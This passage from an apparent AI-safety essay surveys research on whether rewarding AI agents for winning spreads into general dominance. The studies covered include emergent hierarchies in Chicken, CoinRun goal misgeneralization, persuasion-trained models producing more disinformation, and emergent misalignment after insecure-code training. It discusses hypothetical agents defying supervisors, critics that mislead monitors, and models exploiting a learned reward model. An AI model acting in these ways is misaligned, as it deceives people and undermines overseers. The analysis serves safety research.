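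Part of the reason may be that reward functions get little attention in general. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Researchers often reward agents for winning, but mostly to study how they play a particular game. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), two agents played a ball game in which each got a reward when the ball passed the other and a penalty when it missed the ball. When the ball travelled towards one agent, that agent's learned value, or expected reward, fell and its opponent's rose. *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI* (2022) comes closer to a drive for aggression, because one of its agents got extra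 reward for damaging the opponent. The researchers used that agent as a baseline for comparing fighting styles.

A formula for a dominance reward also exists. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes agents whose built-in reward depends on how they do relative to others. One of the human orientations it lists is competitive, which means maximizing the gap between one's own outcome and other people's. With a reward like that, the scheduling agent would gain as much from a rival losing ten machines as from getting ten itself.

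Aggression can also spread from agents with an aggressive reward to agents without one. In one environment of *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), some agents got rewards for being extremely aggressive and destructive, while others trained alongside them without such rewards. The second group still mainly pursued territory but also became fairly aggressive. An AGI might therefore learn aggression from its rivals even if its own developers gave it no reward for dominance.

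*Brain-like AGI project aintelope* describes one group's attempt to build Byrnes's ideas into working agents. The group reports putting a simple agent into a toy world and plans to give groups of agents a few instincts. It hopes to show that these instincts can shape prosocial behaviour, so it isn't aiming to test a dominance reward.

### Hierarchies without a reward for rank

Agents can form a hierarchy even if nothing in their reward function refers to rank. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, put agents in groups of six and repeatedly drew random pairs to play one round of Chicken. Both players choose "hawk" or "dove". The payoff to an agent depends on both choices:

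| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Before choosing, an agent sees only its opponent's ID number. Each agent has its own neural network and learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method.

The payoffs explain why equal agents don't stay equal. If an opponent plays hawk with probability p, playing hawk is worth 5 − 15p on average and playing dove is worth −2p. Hawk is better when p is below 5/13, or about 38%. Suppose agent A plays hawk 40% of the time and agent B 36%. A does better with hawk (−0.4 against −0.72), so it plays hawk more often. B does better with dove (−0.8 against −1.0), so it plays hawk less often. Each agent's shift gives the other more reason to keep shifting, until A always plays hawk and B always plays dove.

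This is compounding, but it comes from the opponent's learning, and it has a ceiling. Once B always gives way, A gets 5 points per meeting and can't get more from B however often they meet. The scheduling agent could likewise go from a slight advantage over a rival to complete control of their disputes without ever liking victory more than it did at first. (In this game the prize and the victory always come together, so the experiment can't tell which of them the agents value.)

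Rachum and colleagues trained 300 groups of agents. The agents settled at roughly evenly spaced levels of aggression, with the top agent usually playing hawk against everyone, the next against everyone but the top agent, and so on. The researchers counted 248 different hierarchies across the groups, and even the most common ones appeared in only three groups each. Ranks were less stable in preliminary runs with higher learning rates, where an agent held one rank for a while and then moved to another.

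Six agents form 15 pairs, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, hierarchies are possible. Only 720 of these are linear, meaning they contain no cycles in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If every pair had settled its relationship independently, about 2% of the groups would have been linear. But only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, so at least 231 of the 300 groups, or 77%, were linear. An agent that dominated one opponent must therefore have been more likely to dominate others.

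The likely reason is that each agent uses one network for all its opponents, so what it learns from beating one changes how it treats the rest. But the networks start with random weights, so some agents may have been slightly more hawkish towards everyone from the beginning. The hierarchies alone don't show which explanation is right.

### How newcomers learned an old order

Another of the group's experiments can distinguish between them. Rachum and colleagues kept two agents from a group with an established hierarchy and replaced the other four with untrained agents. They gave each newcomer the identifying number of the agent it replaced, then trained the newcomers. The relationships that the newcomers formed among themselves tended to match those among the agents they had replaced. The median fidelity was 80%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

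The newcomers' random starting weights had nothing to do with the old order, so they can't explain this. The experienced agents also couldn't tell one newcomer how to treat another. They could only treat each number as they had before. If the experienced agents came from the third and fourth ranks, they would give way to the newcomers with the first- and second-ranked numbers and play hawk against those with the fifth- and sixth-ranked numbers. The first two newcomers would get used to winning and the other two to losing, and they would carry these habits into their encounters with each other.

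This explanation roughly fits the observed median of 80%. If the carry-over is complete, it fixes the relationship between two newcomers whenever an experienced agent ranks between them. If none does, both newcomers have the same record against the experienced agents, and either is equally likely to dominate. In the example, four of the six relationships among the newcomers are fixed and two are left to chance, so the expected match is about 83%. Averaged over all possible pairs of experienced agents, it is 75%.

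Rachum and colleagues present the result as a kind of cultural transmission, but it is also good evidence of a winner effect in artificial agents with no reward for rank. The effect spread from one opponent to another in the same game, as in Leimar and Bshary's simulations. Agents playing Chicken have only their opponents to dominate, and a network whose only input is an opponent's number cannot represent a rule or a supervisor. The researchers suggest having agents take part in several hierarchies at once. That would be a small step towards the missing test, because it could show whether the top agent in one hierarchy enters the next one as a hawk.

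If a company replaced an overbearing agent but kept the agents that had learned to yield to it, those agents might also yield to the replacement and so teach it to be overbearing.

What an agent learns with one opponent spreads to others, but agents also learn about individual opponents. When the researchers replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one in a growing share of rounds, the differences in aggression within pairs shrank, so agents need to tell opponents apart to form a hierarchy.

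The agents' hierarchies resembled those of hens and mice in some ways. For instance, agents at the top and bottom were the least likely to be part of a cycle, as in groups of 12 male mice. But the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most similar to the mice, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the agents and mice learn in the same way.

### Later work on groups of agents

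Other learning methods also break the symmetry between equal agents. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents learned to avoid colliding with each other. They started from symmetric positions, but one ended up doing more of the avoiding. Agents that anticipate how others learn may hold out for longer. Bouteiller et al. (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated populations of 200,000 agents and found that such learners delayed cooperation in Hawk-Dove (also called Chicken). An agent that knows its opponent is still learning has a reason to keep playing hawk until the opponent gives up, as would a brain-like AGI with a good model of its rivals.

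A hierarchy can be measured by influence as well as by counting wins. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) calculates how much a small change in one agent's state would alter another agent's action. An agent counts as a leader if its state affects the others' actions more than theirs affect its own. These agents share a goal, so their leadership is closer to influence than to dominance. The measure could still be useful for the scheduling agent, because its rivals might plan their day around it without ever entering a dispute.

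Language models also respond to rank. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), researchers told one copy of a small OpenAI model that it was a senior expert and team leader, and another copy that it was a junior trainee. The junior copy deferred more. When the researchers gave the higher rank to the weaker of two different models, the effect disappeared and both deferred about 75% of the time. These models had learned from human writing how people of different ranks behave, and they were assigned their ranks without winning anything. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of victories, which is where the danger from a dominance reward lies.

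*Selection as Power* (2026) reports a result that looks more like unlimited compounding. A system repeatedly chooses which of several agents to use, and reinforcement makes it favour agents it has chosen before. Without constraints, the most popular agent's share rose steadily towards 100%, and it rose faster with a higher learning rate. With constraints on how far the system could lean towards one agent, the share still rose but levelled off below 100%. The system's preference for an agent grows here whether or not the agent wants anything.

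### The coin and the wall

Whether a taste for winning spreads to rules and supervisors depends on what the agent has learned to value in a win. The best-known experiment on this question used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The coin, worth 10 points, was the only reward. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

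An agent that runs to the end of a level will pick up many coins by accident, so raw scores are misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to solve the problem, trained a standard agent in the same way. The agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% that a baseline agent got. The trained agent ran straight past coins, and its higher score might only mean that it was better at staying alive.

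The CoinRun agents had the right reward function but learned the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call goal misgeneralization. Learned value can be narrower or wider than the reward, and in these agents it was both. They attached no value to a coin in the middle of a level, and they headed for level ends where there was no coin. The scheduling agent could likewise assign credit to the wrong part of a win. If it learned to value a short queue, its dominance reward would have produced an efficient scheduler, but if it learned to value others losing access, it might start evicting research groups.

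Another experiment tested whether agents would follow colour or shape. The researchers trained agents to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in their training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network and the learning method. Developers who reward an AGI for victories would similarly not know in advance which feature of a victory it will learn to value.

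Agents also came to value a means to reward even when they had more of it than they could use. In a maze with keys and chests, they earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Some got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys in a corner of the screen, which show what the player is carrying. The scheduling agent might likewise keep adding to its reserve of jobs long after it had more than it could use.

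The trained agents could not learn from their mistakes during these tests. If an agent kept training with the coins moved, it would no longer get a reward for reaching the end of the level, and the value it assigns to running there should fade, as in the sideways-spread calculation for unrewarded contests. The experiments show how far a mistaken value carries over when an agent first meets a new situation, but not how long it lasts.

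### Varied training can make things worse

More varied training reduces goal misgeneralization. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also learned to find coins in the rest of the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why ordinary training can fail to correct mistakes that occur only in rare cases. If one training contest in 1,000 is with the supervisor, and the agent loses 1 point by treating her like any other rival, its average loss is only 0.001 points per contest. Ordinary training therefore does little to correct the mistake. The paper proposes training the agent to minimize its largest regret, where regret is the difference between the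 best possible score in a situation and the agent's own. The 1-point loss then counts in full, however rare contests with the supervisor are. The paper proves that this kind of training is robust to goal misgeneralization, while ordinary training is vulnerable when the cases that reveal the wrong goal are rare enough.

Both remedies bring an agent's learned goal closer to its reward function. Developers want this with a coin reward, but it could be the opposite of what they want with a dominance reward, because an agent that has learned exactly what triggers that reward will want surrender from everyone who can surrender, including its supervisor. Developers would first have to make the reward function penalize the supervisor's defeat. Varied training would then help the agent learn this exception.

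### What the critic learned

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agents' internals, so their experiment comes closest to the missing test. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The critic assigned much higher values to images from the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. An analysis of which parts of the image affected the critic's estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

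The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the end wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. The researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

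This means that monitoring an AGI by reading its critic could be misleading. The scheduling agent's critic, for example, might assign a low value to defying the supervisor even though its actor does it out of habit. But this gap between critic and actor may matter less in a brain-like AGI. In PPO, the critic helps train the actor but doesn't affect what the agent does after training. In Byrnes's model, the critic evaluates plans as the agent considers them, so the agent should usually reject plans with a low value. Errors in the critic would therefore affect behaviour more directly than they did in CoinRun.

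A critic's design also affects how far its estimates carry over. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critic for training language models to reason, a conventional "discriminative" critic and a "generative" one that uses a language model's ability to produce text. Both learned from the same mathematical problems. The generative critic's squared error was only modestly lower on problems like those in training, but it was less than half the conventional critic's on problems from a harder mathematics competition.

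A critic of this kind would make fewer of the mistakes seen in CoinRun, but it wouldn't necessarily be safer. If the dominance reward responds when a supervisor backs down, an accurate critic will predict that reward before the agent has ever tried to make a supervisor back down, while a poor critic may not. Better critics should spread less value to victories that bring no reward and more to those that do.

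In *Value Internalization* (2024), an agent learns to reward itself. A simulated caregiver gives the agent social rewards, and the agent trains an internal model to predict them. When the caregiver is absent, the model's predictions replace the reward. If the model generalizes to a new environment, the agent could keep learning there without external reward. Byrnes calls this upstream generalization, and it could preserve the scheduling agent's taste for beating the 40% rule. *Value Internalization* also notes that such a model may differ from what the caregiver intended, so that the agent learns to exploit the model's errors.

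### Language models that compete for an audience

Some researchers have trained language models directly on winning. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model produced two messages, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the message that most readers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Afterwards, another model checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. The percentages of harmful messages were:

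| | Qwen: before | Winning messages | Plus comments | Llama: before | Winning messages | Plus comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
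| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Nearly all the rates rose, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by more than a quarter in the version with comments. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. For example, the paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%.

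Training made the messages more persuasive, and real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. But Qwen's misrepresentation in sales rose by more than half after training on winning messages, while its win rate against the original model rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If lying had helped it win, one would expect a bigger gain. Training on its own output may have changed the model in ways that had little to do with success. Comparing it with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would help settle this.

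These models learned that certain messages win, but not that winning is good. Each was competing with another sample of its own writing. El and Zou also tested the sales models only on sales, so the results don't show whether a model that had learned to mislead customers would also mislead voters. They could test that with the models they already have.

### From insecure code to wider misconduct

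Training a language model to misbehave in one task can make it misbehave in very different ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) builds on an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful and toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a coding version of Qwen2.5.

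The control conditions are more informative than the effect itself. Models trained on secure code didn't misbehave, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching or testing a security scanner. The answers in the two insecure sets are identical, so the misbehavior must have depended on whether the request made the flaws look harmful or legitimate, rather than on a habit of writing flawed code.

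Giordani measured how each training example would change a Qwen model's weights. Examples from the same set pushed the weights in similar directions, while those from different sets pushed them in unrelated or opposite directions, even though the model was learning to produce the same code. If contests work the same way, the scheduling agent might learn one thing from threatening a program that its developers have described as a sparring partner, and another from threatening a research group that needs its machines. Developers could try to keep dominance from spreading by making clear in training where threats are allowed. No one seems to have tested this with rewards for winning, and an agent that learned to threaten only when allowed would still need to judge correctly when that is.

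Researchers disagree about what changes in these models. One interpretation is that narrow training creates a new, general disposition to do harm. Giordani thinks it weakens restraints from earlier training, so that the model returns to how it was before that training. He compared the probabilities that three versions of Qwen assigned to the sentence "I wish I could kill humans who are dangerous to me". The probability was low for the well-behaved version, and much higher for both the original version and the one trained on insecure code, which gave similar results.

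This would correspond to the brake on fighting that weakens with experience in mice. But Giordani's comparison of the three versions could have another explanation. The version trained on insecure code was also less certain about the next word, and a model that had become less certain about everything would give more probability to harmful sentences along with many others. Giordani says that his analysis of the training signals isn't definitive causal proof.

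He also found a direction in the model's internal activity that insecure code and other harmful answers have in common. In terms of the linear critic, the two share a feature, so training on one changes the other. El and Zou cite related work in which a very small adjustment to a model triggered broad misconduct, which fits the idea that much of this misconduct depends on a few shared features. They also cite a defence that penalizes a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which reduced the misconduct but made the model worse at the task.

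### Why language models may exaggerate the spread

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains it on insecure code. In that writing, people who secretly sabotage someone's software tend to be malicious in other ways, so the model already has features that link one kind of misconduct to another when the narrow training begins. A brain-like AGI that had only ever managed a computing queue would have no such links, and its victories might teach it nothing about lying or sabotage.

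That difference could be temporary, since a capable AGI would probably learn about people by reading the same books. It would then know that tyrants who win one war often start another. But on Byrnes's account, that knowledge wouldn't keep a second war attractive unless reward followed.

The training methods also differ. The models trained on insecure code and winning messages learned by imitating examples, without a critic to estimate value. Their training never involved trying a new kind of misconduct and getting less reward than expected, so it did not correct misconduct that spread too far. Broad misconduct in a language model may therefore persist where a critic that kept learning would have corrected it.

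Human concepts can also limit the spread, as the teaching examples did. People have written a great deal about chess champions who are gentle away from the board and lawyers who are ruthless only in court. An agent that understood its victories in those terms might want to win only within the game. An agent that had learned only from withdrawal messages could not limit its desire to win in this way, because it would have no concept of a game.
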